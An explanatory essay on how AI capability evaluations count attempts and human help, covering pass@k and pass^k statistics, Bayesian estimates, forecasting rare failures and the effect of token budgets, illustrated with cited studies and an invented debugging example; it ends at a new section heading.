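# Counting attempts and human effort in evaluations of AI capability

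## Where human effort enters an AI result

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can and cannot do. Developers and regulators use these evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to release, and companies use them to judge whether it could take over some of their work (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*). The systems are mostly large language models, which now write software, look for security flaws and prove theorems, often working unsupervised over many steps. The public usually hears the result as a score or a single claim that the model solved the problem. That claim often leaves out how many attempts failed first and how much human work went into the success.

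In an invented example, an engineer asks a model to find and repair the fault that makes a large program crash. On each attempt, the model starts from a clean copy of the program and works until it returns a patch. The program still crashes with each of the first thirteen patches, so she discards them. She rewrites her prompt after the second, fifth and ninth failures. During the fourteenth attempt, she notices the model searching the wrong part of the code and tells it which function to look at. That patch works. By then she has rewritten the prompt three times, given one hint and rejected thirteen patches.

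The model's first patch failed to repair the program. Given fourteen attempts, the model succeeded, at least for someone who can tell the working patch from the thirteen broken ones. An engineer also helped, so the fault was fixed by an expert working with the model, and we do not know whether she would have fixed it alone, and sooner.

One of the fourteen attempts succeeded, but the attempts were not repeats of the same trial, because the engineer used four different prompts. She used the last prompt five times, and the model failed all four times she gave no hint. Her record contains no case of the model repairing the program without someone telling it where to look.

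In July 2025, when AI companies announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the mathematician Terence Tao warned against treating capability as a single quantity. He wrote, in a statement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, that it can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources, the assistance and how people report the results. He imagined a team leader who rewrites the exam questions in a friendlier form, steers students away from dead ends and hands in only the best of six solutions. If no solution is any good, the leader quietly withdraws the team. The students still write every word, but a team that might not always reach bronze under exam conditions might now reach gold reliably.

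The post that contains Tao's statement also includes the fair reply that almost any ordinary high-school student given nearly all of that help, except internet searches, proof software and outright giveaways, would still almost always score zero. So a heavily assisted success is evidence of some real ability, but it is hard to say which ability and whose it is.

### Set-up, steering and selection

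An *attempt* is one run of a model on a task, from a fresh start to success or a set limit. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of software agents, for example, every attempt begins in a fresh workspace with the same task, access and verification settings. A *checker* is whatever decides whether an output is correct. It may be a test program, a proof assistant (software that verifies a formal proof line by line), another model or a human expert. In the invented case, the checker is the engineer, who relies partly on the program's crashes.

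Human effort in an AI result falls into three kinds. *Set-up effort* is work that someone does once, before the attempts begin, and can reuse across them, such as refining a prompt or connecting the model to tools. *Steering* is giving hints, making corrections and making decisions while the model is working. *Selection effort* is checking outputs and choosing which to keep.

These kinds of effort differ most in how the time they take grows with the number of faults. If the three prompt rewrites took the engineer two hours in total, and the final prompt also works for the next hundred faults, that comes to little more than a minute per fault. But if she spent ten minutes on each of the thirteen patches she rejected, that took more than two hours for this fault alone, and she will spend as long again on the next one if it is as hard. Steering also has to be repeated, since a hint about one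 function doesn't help with a fault somewhere else.

Prompt rewriting is hard to classify because it can be either set-up effort or a hint. An instruction to run the program before returning a patch would help with almost any fault, so it is set-up effort. A statement that the crash occurs only when two users log in at once is a fact about this fault, which the engineer may have learned from watching earlier attempts fail, so it works like a hint even though it is part of the prompt. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, usefully distinguishes between what a system retains from earlier work and the help it receives during the current task. One of his examples of such help, an input that names the faulty function without supplying the repair, is very close to the engineer's hint. A practical test is whether the prompt still helps on a different task.

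Some human intervention has little to do with the ability under test, such as solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to keep out automated visitors, or dealing with a server failure during a run. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, would let people clear such obstacles if they record when, why and how they stepped in. But when the task is to find and fix a fault in code, telling the model which function to examine does much of the task for it.

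People can sometimes convert selection effort into set-up effort. If the engineer writes a good test program on the first day, the computer can reject the thirteen bad patches without her reading them. This works well for code, but much less well for a laboratory plan or a proof in ordinary prose, where someone with the right training may have to read every candidate. Sunehag calls a test *sound* if every output that passes it meets the real goal. Even for code, a finite set of tests can easily fall short of this, because a program that merely stores the expected answers will pass and then fail on a new input.

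Automation also makes it less clear what counts as one attempt. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* describes the "best-of-n" strategy, in which a model generates several solutions, grades them itself and submits the strongest. The article compares this to several students working separately and then meeting to choose which solution to hand in. Anyone who sees only the submission might take it for a single attempt. Nature's 2026 coverage of a mathematics test for AI uses the word *harness* for an automated system that has one chatbot answer a question and another check the answer, often going back and forth many times.

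Sunehag proposes that evaluators state where the boundary of the system lies. If the boundary encloses the whole workflow, the prompts, retries and checks that software carries out are the system's own work and count toward the resources it used. If it encloses only the model, they are outside help. A hint from a person is outside help in both cases. Either boundary is legitimate, but a comparison between two systems means little if the evaluator draws the boundary differently for each.

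*Elicitation* is the work of bringing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, surrounding software or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes generating several responses and choosing the best among the techniques. Elicitation can therefore involve selection as well as set-up, so readers can't tell from the phrase "strong elicitation" alone how much of the work a user would have to repeat.

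### Three questions behind the word "can"

An evaluator may want to know whether a model can ever do a task, whether it does the task reliably, or what a particular person could achieve with the model. Much of the confusion over results comes from treating evidence about one of these as an answer to another, and the research literature adds to the confusion by calling all three "capability".

A single unaided success settles *whether the model can ever do it*. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reserves "capability" for this sense, meaning whether a correct answer is among the responses a model can realistically generate, and uses "accuracy" for the chance of success in one attempt. The usual measure of capability in this sense is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Failure is much weaker evidence than success. If the engineer had given up after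 thirteen attempts, she would not have known whether the fourteenth, or a fourth rewrite of the prompt, would have worked.

When most people say that a colleague can do something, they mean that the colleague can do it *reliably*. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, build reliability into the definition: roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) distinguishes stable capability from "lucky guesses". On either account, the engineer's model has not yet shown that it can repair the program, although it may well be able to in the looser sense of "capability".

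*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a made-up example in which a model attempts each of ten problems four times. It solves nine of them at least once but none all four times, so it scores 90% if one success is enough and zero if every attempt must succeed. A model that had lost the ability to solve some of the problems would show a different pattern, but an average score alone might not distinguish the two.

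*What a particular person could achieve with the model* depends on the user as well as the model. It is measured by *uplift*, which is how much better or faster people do a task with the model than with the tools they already had. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares people's existing resources to the rungs of a ladder. Experts, companies and states start with different rungs in place, so the same model adds different amounts for each. The engineer's success does not measure uplift, because nobody knows how long she would have taken without the model.

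Carro and colleagues exclude studies of this sort from their definition of a capability evaluation. They class them as impact evaluations, which treat the AI's assistance as an intervention and measure its effect on people. But safety assessments often need to measure that effect. For example, testing a model by itself doesn't show how much it might help an amateur do something dangerous.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A model that never finishes a task alone may still save an expert a day's work. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may be useless to a novice who cannot recognise the success, but very useful to someone with an automatic checker and a modest budget.

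### Why evaluators and buyers worry about opposite errors

Safety evaluators usually begin from a *threat model*, a description of who might cause harm, with what skill and resources, and how. Many AI developers also set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. If an evaluator understates what a model can do, the model may be released without those safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that developers may prefer to examine too many models rather than too few, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests.

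Evaluators are also outnumbered by the people who might use a model. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, pointed out that users of a widely available model may try many different approaches, and that it is hard to estimate the limit of what clever prompting and tools might achieve. Someone who steals a model, or downloads a published one, can also train it further. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* accordingly treats a capability evaluation as a way to set an upper bound on how well particular models will score. On that view, if the fourteenth attempt at a task succeeds, the evaluator should count the success and take little reassurance from the thirteen failures before it.

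Still, an evaluator can take this too far. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching the elicitation to what the relevant adversaries would realistically do, given their resources and alternatives. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in their elicitation skill, their computing power, and whether they know enough to write good prompts and assess the outputs. A hostile government could easily supply the engineer's hint, but an amateur who doesn't know which function is at fault could not, so the fourteenth attempt may never happen in a threat model built around that amateur. The same record can therefore put a model above or below a risk threshold, depending on whose help the evaluator allows.

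For a buyer, the thirteen failures matter most. The company pays for every attempt and for the engineer's afternoon, and it needs to know how the system will perform in routine use by an ordinary employee. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, expects businesses and governments to need good measurement to decide how best to adopt AI. Overstating capability is the costly error here, because it leads to contracts and staffing plans based on a best case.

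Readers of announcements have the same worry and less information. They seldom see the discarded outputs and never learn about the team that withdrew. Scientific American reported that, after the 2025 olympiad, the contest's president said his organisation could not validate the methods behind the AI results. Kapoor and colleagues warn that headline results can exaggerate how independently a system worked unless someone has carefully documented the human interventions.

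Published scores can be too high or too low, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Developers can train a model towards any task precise enough to grade automatically, which inflates its score relative to messier work. The same tests often run on small budgets and count a blocked web page as a failure, which deflates the score. Readers therefore cannot correct a score reported on its own by assuming that it errs in one direction. Shared reporting practices would help, but *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the American standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

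## Pass@k and the probability of one success in many attempts

After the engineer's one success in fourteen attempts, a safety evaluator would want to know how likely the model is to succeed at least once in another ten or another thousand. Pass@k gives that probability, but it doesn't account for the resources the attempts use. It assumes that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others, and that someone or something will recognise a success.

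The measure took its present form in 2021, when Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested Codex, an early model for writing computer code. Their test set, HumanEval, contained short programming tasks, typically solvable with a single function of under 20 lines. The model could easily write dozens of candidate functions and a test program could check them all, so it made sense to measure whether any of them worked. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, argue that software agents have changed the situation, because an agent may take a long time over each attempt and an engineer at work runs it once and needs it to succeed.

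### From a count of successes to an estimate

If the per-attempt success rate is p, a single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a success rate of 10% has a pass@10 of 65% and a pass@50 of more than 99%.

In practice nobody knows p. The evaluator runs n attempts and counts c successes. Suppose she runs 20 and sees two succeed. She could put the observed rate of 10% into the formula and report a pass@10 of 65%. Chen and colleagues used a different estimator:

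pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula works as if the evaluator wrote her 20 results on cards and drew ten without putting any back. There are 184,756 possible sets of ten cards, and 43,758 of them, or 24%, contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@10 is 76%.

Putting 10% into the simple formula amounts to returning each card to the pack before drawing the next. The evaluator can then draw the same failure more than once, so she is more likely to miss both successes.

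The estimator of Chen and colleagues is preferable to the simple formula because, over many evaluations, it equals the true pass@k on average. Suppose the true success rate is 10%, so that the true pass@10 is 65%. Some evaluations of 20 attempts will find no successes, and others will find one, two or three. Across all such evaluations, the estimator of Chen and colleagues averages 65%, while the simple formula averages about 57%. The simple formula is too low because pass@10 rises steeply at first as the success rate increases and then flattens, so an unlucky count lowers the result by more than a lucky count raises it.

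The pass@k estimator is right on average but can be badly wrong in a single evaluation. With 20 attempts, it gives a pass@10 of 0% after no successes, 50% after one, 76% after two and 89% after three. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the true pass@10 is 65%, but about one evaluation in eight will have no successes and so give an estimate of zero. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 29 percentage points. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the exact variance from the overlap between two groups of k attempts drawn from the same n attempts. When k equals n, there is only one possible group, so the estimate for a task can only be 0% or 100%.

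Averaging over many tasks reduces the error, but by less than a naive calculation implies. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and found an average success rate of 48%. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points when they grouped the attempts by task, and 2.5 points when they wrongly treated all 400 attempts as separate tasks. Extra attempts at the same 20 tasks only slightly improve an estimate of how the model would do on other tasks of the same sort.

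Jiang and colleagues also describe software that miscalculates pass@k by setting n to the number of unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program) instead of the number of attempts. A single program that passes four of its ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 98%, and one that passes two of five gets 100%, although both programs are broken. In their simulated benchmark, the mistaken count gave scores of 96% to 98%, while the correct count gave 0% to 12%. The simulation measures how large the error can be, but not how often evaluators make it.

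### What an average over tasks hides

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so different models can have the same score. Suppose model A succeeds 10% of the time on every task, while model B always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%. With ten attempts per task, A solves 65% of the tasks and B still solves 10%. An evaluator who put the overall success rate into the pass@k formula would report 65% for both, so she has to estimate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

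*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure, Cover@τ, that distinguishes the two models. It is the share of tasks on which the per-attempt success rate is at least a threshold τ. For model A, Cover@τ is 100% at any threshold up to 10% and zero above that. For model B, it is 10% at every threshold above zero.

Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, where threshold τ has weight k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). When k is 1, the weights are equal, so pass@1 is the average success rate. When k is 10, thresholds below 10% carry 65% of the weight. Model A covers every task at those thresholds and so has a pass@10 of 65%. When k is 1,000, thresholds below 0.5% carry over 99% of the weight. As k grows further, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the model has any chance of solving, so a task it solves once in 10,000 attempts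 eventually counts as much as one it solves every time.

This matters most where a model can guess. One set of probability problems in the study had only 30 different answers. Random guesses among them would solve a given problem within 100 attempts about 97% of the time. The study's untrained starting model reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 attempts, which is poor evidence that it could do the mathematics. The objection is much weaker for a long program or a formal proof, since almost no random text would pass the check.

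The choice of threshold can also change which model looks better. Dragoi and colleagues trained the same starting model with several methods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers as it practises on problems. On a set of integration problems, the version trained with GRPO solved 66% of the tasks at least a fifth of the time, compared with 62% for the version trained with KL-Cov. At a threshold of four-fifths, the KL-Cov version led by 56% to 49%.

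Milletarì and Kundu report a similar case from business software. Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate of Qwen-3.8-27b in all five of their scenarios, for example from 48% to 62% on banking support. The overall difference between the old and new versions was no longer statistically significant by pass@5 and had almost vanished by pass@20. They conclude that the training mainly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve. A safety evaluator who looked only at pass@20 would therefore miss nearly all of the large improvement that a bank would notice when running each task once.

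### The probability of succeeding every time

Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k for a single task with success rate p. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, introduced it in 2024. Given c successes in n attempts, its unbiased estimator is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of sets of k attempts that contain only successes. A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Pass^10 also reverses the order of the two invented models, since it is 10% for model B and one in ten billion for model A.

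Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Key Findings* the reliability evaluation of Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They call the gap between pass@k and pass^k "substantial across all models". Accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of model development, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Princeton group suggests that larger models vary more from one attempt to the next because they have more ways to solve a task.

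Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put figures on the gap for questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 136 families of four closely related questions and gave each question to 18 models six times, without tools. They define two measures for a family. Family pass@4 is the probability of at least one success in 16 attempts, four at each question, and family pass^4 is the probability that all 16 succeed. These are the results for four of the models:

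| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | family pass@4 | family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The five best models each had a family pass@4 of 100%, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt and 29.4 points behind when all 16 attempts must succeed. Part of that gap comes from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures. Without the refusals, Claude would have scored 67.4%.

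These gaps are wide partly by design. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in their trial group had failed it, so the exam produces more failures than everyday use would. The family gap also compares the most lenient rule, one success in 16, with the strictest. On individual questions, the gap for GPT-6.2 Astra is only 0.4 points. If every question had the same 97.8% chance of success, the model would answer correctly four times in a row 91.5% of the time, but the measured figure is 97.5%. Its failures therefore fall mostly on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong, which makes it more like model B than model A. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and extra attempts would probably help little with those.

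### What a run of failures proves

If a model fails 100 times out of 100, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to 100. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, the standard error calculated from the observed rate is also zero, so the result looks certain. But a model with a true success rate of 3% would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, so 100 failures rule out only rates above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 100 attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time.

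The 3% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. A safety evaluator cannot tell which from the failures alone. In general, n failures in a row rule out rates above roughly 3/n, so she needs about 3,000 failures to rule out rates above one in a thousand. That would offer little reassurance if an attacker could make 1,000 attempts, because at a rate of one in a thousand the attacker would still have a 63% chance of at least one success. To show that the attacker's chance is below 5%, she would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

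### Predicting success at very large k

Few evaluators can run that many attempts, and the estimator of Chen and colleagues cannot be used when k exceeds n. Researchers have therefore tried to predict pass@k at large k from small samples. This is difficult because pass@k at large k depends mainly on the hardest tasks. On any single task, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this probability over a benchmark can shrink much more slowly, because a few tasks with tiny success rates eventually account for nearly all the remaining failures.

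The most common method for predicting pass@k at larger k plots pass@k against k on logarithmic scales, fits a straight line and extends it. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain that this goes wrong because the points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and because the straight-line pattern may appear only at values of k larger than the evaluator tested. The extended line sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. A second method sorts tasks into bins by their observed success rate and fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between zero and one. Its predictions at large k were consistently too low.

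Kazdan and colleagues fit the beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and attempts on each task. They give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. Pass@1000 is almost the same whether a task's success rate is 25% or 75%, so attempts at easy tasks are largely wasted. They compared their predictions with records of 10,000 attempts per task, covering programming, mathematics and harmful requests. Their method came closest to the true values across the models and datasets.

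Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that any such forecast depends on an assumption that evaluators cannot check with the data. For example, with one attempt per task, models A and B both succeed on a tenth of the tasks, so an evaluator cannot tell them apart however many tasks are added. Two attempts per task reveal the difference, because A succeeds twice on 1% of tasks and B on 10%. Each further attempt per task reveals one more feature of how the success rates are spread. With n attempts per task, some features stay hidden however many tasks there are, and pass@k for k above n generally depends on them.

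Singh and Singh tested how much this matters using public records of 10,000 attempts per task by two versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. They calculated the share of tasks that would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, and the range of answers that would fit the data from only 16 attempts per task. They also fitted a beta distribution to the results of 64 attempts per task.

| Test set and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range consistent with 16 attempts per task | Beta forecast from 64 attempts per task |
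|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH), smaller Llama 3 | 6.6% | 0.09% to 17% | 8.7% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH), larger Llama 3 | 3.0% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 4.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), larger Llama 3 | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.001% |
| Programming contests (CodeContests), larger Llama 3 | 68% | 50% to 78% | 72% |

In the second row, the top of the range is more than 2,600 times the bottom. Singh and Singh found that 64 attempts per task would narrow both MATH ranges to within about 4%, so an evaluator who wants to forecast far ahead should generally use her budget for more attempts per task.

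The beta forecasts of the unsolved share were 6% to 43% too high on three of the sets, and about 200 times too low on school mathematics. In that set, the model solved one task only 13 times in 10,000 and every other task more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve fitted to so many easy tasks gives almost no probability to a task that hard. In pass@1000 terms, the error is the difference between 99.8% and 99.999%, which hardly matters for comparing scores but matters a great deal to someone who needs to know whether any task will remain unsolved. Singh and Singh gave every task the same number of attempts, so their test does not show how well the method works when it concentrates attempts on hard tasks, as Kazdan and colleagues recommend.

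Companies whose models answer billions of different requests face a related problem, because a few of those requests may draw out a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a harmful answer for each request in a small test, then extends the trend in the ten highest probabilities to predict the probability for the worst request in a much larger set. When 900 requests were used to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst request were that close. This is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as close if the true risk were 10%. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical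 model.

### The case for Bayesian estimates

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes ranking models by a Bayesian estimate of their success rate instead of pass@k. A Bayesian estimate begins with a *prior*, which describes how plausible each success rate is before any testing, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at first, c successes in n attempts give an estimate of (c + 1) / (n + 2). For no successes in 100 attempts, the estimate is about 1%, with a range that extends up to about 3%, so the evaluator no longer has to report a zero with no uncertainty around it. The paper also advises against declaring one model better than another if their ranges overlap.

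The tests covered eleven models and four sets of competition mathematics problems, with up to 80 attempts per problem. On one set, HMMT, the Bayesian ranking settled after about 44 attempts on average, while rankings by pass@k took about 70. On another, BrUMO, the figures were about 27 and 49. On the other two sets, the pass@k rankings often failed to settle.

This is good evidence that pass@k is an inefficient way to find out which model has the higher average success rate. It is weaker evidence for Bayesian methods, because Hariri and colleagues prove that, with that prior, their estimate ranks models in the same order as the plain average. Their reference ranking also used the average success rate, taken over 80 attempts. By that measure, models A and B are tied, although one solves far more tasks when it has ten attempts.

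The choice of prior matters much more at large k. If an evaluator treats all success rates as equally plausible and sees 16 failures in 16 attempts at a task, the estimated pass@1000 for that task is about 98%. In the programming contests that Singh and Singh examined, the model failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 tasks. Even with that much data, the estimated share of tasks unsolved after 1,000 attempts depends on how those 87 are treated. It is 71% if their success rate is exactly zero, and 68% under a common prior that allows them a very small chance of success.

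### When attempts are not independent

All of these formulas assume that attempts at the same task succeed or fail independently. This assumption fails completely when the evaluator sets the model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero. The model then gives the same answer to the same prompt each time, so 100 attempts are no more likely to include a success than one.

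Attempts can also share a hidden condition. Suppose an agent relies on a website that is down on half of all days, and succeeds 20% of the time when the site is up and never when it is down. Its average success rate is 10%, but ten attempts on a single day will include at least one success only 45% of the time, whereas the formula gives 65%. An evaluator who ran all 100 attempts on a day when the site was down would see no successes, and her upper limit of 3% would apply only to such days.

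Kelly and colleagues offer some evidence on whether a model's failures on related questions are independent. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of individual questions correctly on all four attempts. If its failures on the four questions in a family were independent, it would have done this for every question in 77.4% of families, and the actual figure was 80.5%. For the twelve best models, the difference was between 1.9 and 7.8 percentage points. Failing one question was therefore only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the family. This suggests that rewording a failed request may help, although many of the variants in the exam changed the answer as well as the wording. Trying a different model may help less. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and there were few failures on the other three.

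Attempts often depend on earlier ones by design. A model may read the error message from its last attempt, or a person may rewrite the prompt after seeing what went wrong. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods from their predictions because the success rate changes between attempts. If the changes help, the true chance of success can be much higher than the formula gives. The engineer's fourteen attempts were dependent in this way, so no single value of p describes them all. Even the four unaided failures of her final prompt rule out only success rates above about 53%.

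## Token budgets and the cost of a success

Pass@k counts each attempt as one, whether the model writes a short function or carries out a long attack on a computer network. Evaluators often limit each attempt with a *token budget*, the maximum number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model may read and write before they stop it.

An evaluator with a budget of ten million tokens can let the model make one attempt of ten million (*serial* use) or ten separate attempts of one million (*parallel* use). If the task takes three million tokens, every one-million-token attempt will fail, however many the model makes. A long attempt leaves room to explore, test and repair mistakes. But the model can also settle on a wrong idea early and use the rest of its tokens on it, when a fresh start might have avoided the error. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared the two approaches on open-ended tasks.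 Agents making one long attempt improved quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually did worse than independent attempts would have done with the same number of tokens.

### How much larger budgets gain

The fullest evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute (AISI). They tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) on five public benchmarks. They also included AISI's earlier results for ten models on one hacking benchmark and five on another. Each model made five attempts at each task under each set of rules, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens.

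A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when an attempt on the public benchmarks passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. In one version of the test, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct or how many points it had earned, and ended the attempt after a fully correct answer. A separate model ended any attempt in which the first model began repeating the same answer.

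A single attempt in this study can therefore contain many answers, and it counts as a success if any of them is correct, even if the model later replaced that answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the version without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

The next table gives the average gain when the budget is raised from the top of the range typical of published evaluations to the study's limit.

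| Benchmark | Field | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Software and command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to large programs | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
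| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from one million tokens to ten million. The mathematics figure is the least reliable because it comes from twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

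On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little where feedback is weak or absent. That fits the HealthBench result, but it doesn't explain Humanity's Last Exam, where the models gained 8.3 points with no tools or feedback.

Larger token budgets substantially raised success rates on the hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If going from 10 million to 20 million tokens gains five points, the next five points take another 20 million tokens,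 and the five after that take another 40 million. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained more from large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. A low cap can therefore hide much of the difference between two generations. It also shortens estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off at some number of tokens in every release period it examined. The two findings are compatible if newer models level off at higher numbers of tokens, as they generally did on FrontierMath.

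Readers often can't tell which part of the curve a published score comes from. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget.

### Short attempts, resubmission and feedback

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens, and measured how much models gained by submitting more than one answer.

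| Benchmark | Success with one long attempt | Success with ten short attempts | Gain from resubmitting without feedback | Gain from resubmitting with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
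| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |

On every benchmark, splitting a large enough token budget into ten short attempts worked better on average than using it for one long attempt. The budget had to be at least about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and about 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro, where a model must read and change a large program. Splitting helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

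The 28-point gain on HealthBench is probably too high. A small model graded the answers. In a sample where two stronger models agreed on the score, it marked 17% of answers more than 0.2 too high, on a scale of roughly zero to one, and about as many too low. A question counted as solved if any of its ten attempts scored above a cut-off, so one mark that was too high was enough. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, but that applies to an average, not to the best of ten attempts.

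Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25 points with feedback and 9 points without it. Feedback had a smaller effect on SWE-Bench Pro and no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

Telling a model that its answer is wrong gives it information it did not work out itself, which rules out one answer and shows that it should keep searching. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model told of each mistake can guarantee the right answer by its fourth try without understanding the question. McFadyen and colleagues left multiple-choice questions out of Humanity's Last Exam to prevent such guessing. Without feedback, a model has no outside reason to abandon a wrong answer. On this exam, 98% of attempts without feedback ended because the model kept repeating itself, long before the budget ran out.

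Whether an evaluator should allow this help depends on whether it would be available outside the test. A programmer can run the test program again, and an attacker can usually see whether an attack has reached the data. Someone with an unanswered scientific question has no answer key, so the 9-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is a better guide than the 25-point gain to what that person could expect. Even the smaller gain depends on somebody being able to pick out the correct answer from those the model submitted.

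### Expected cost per success

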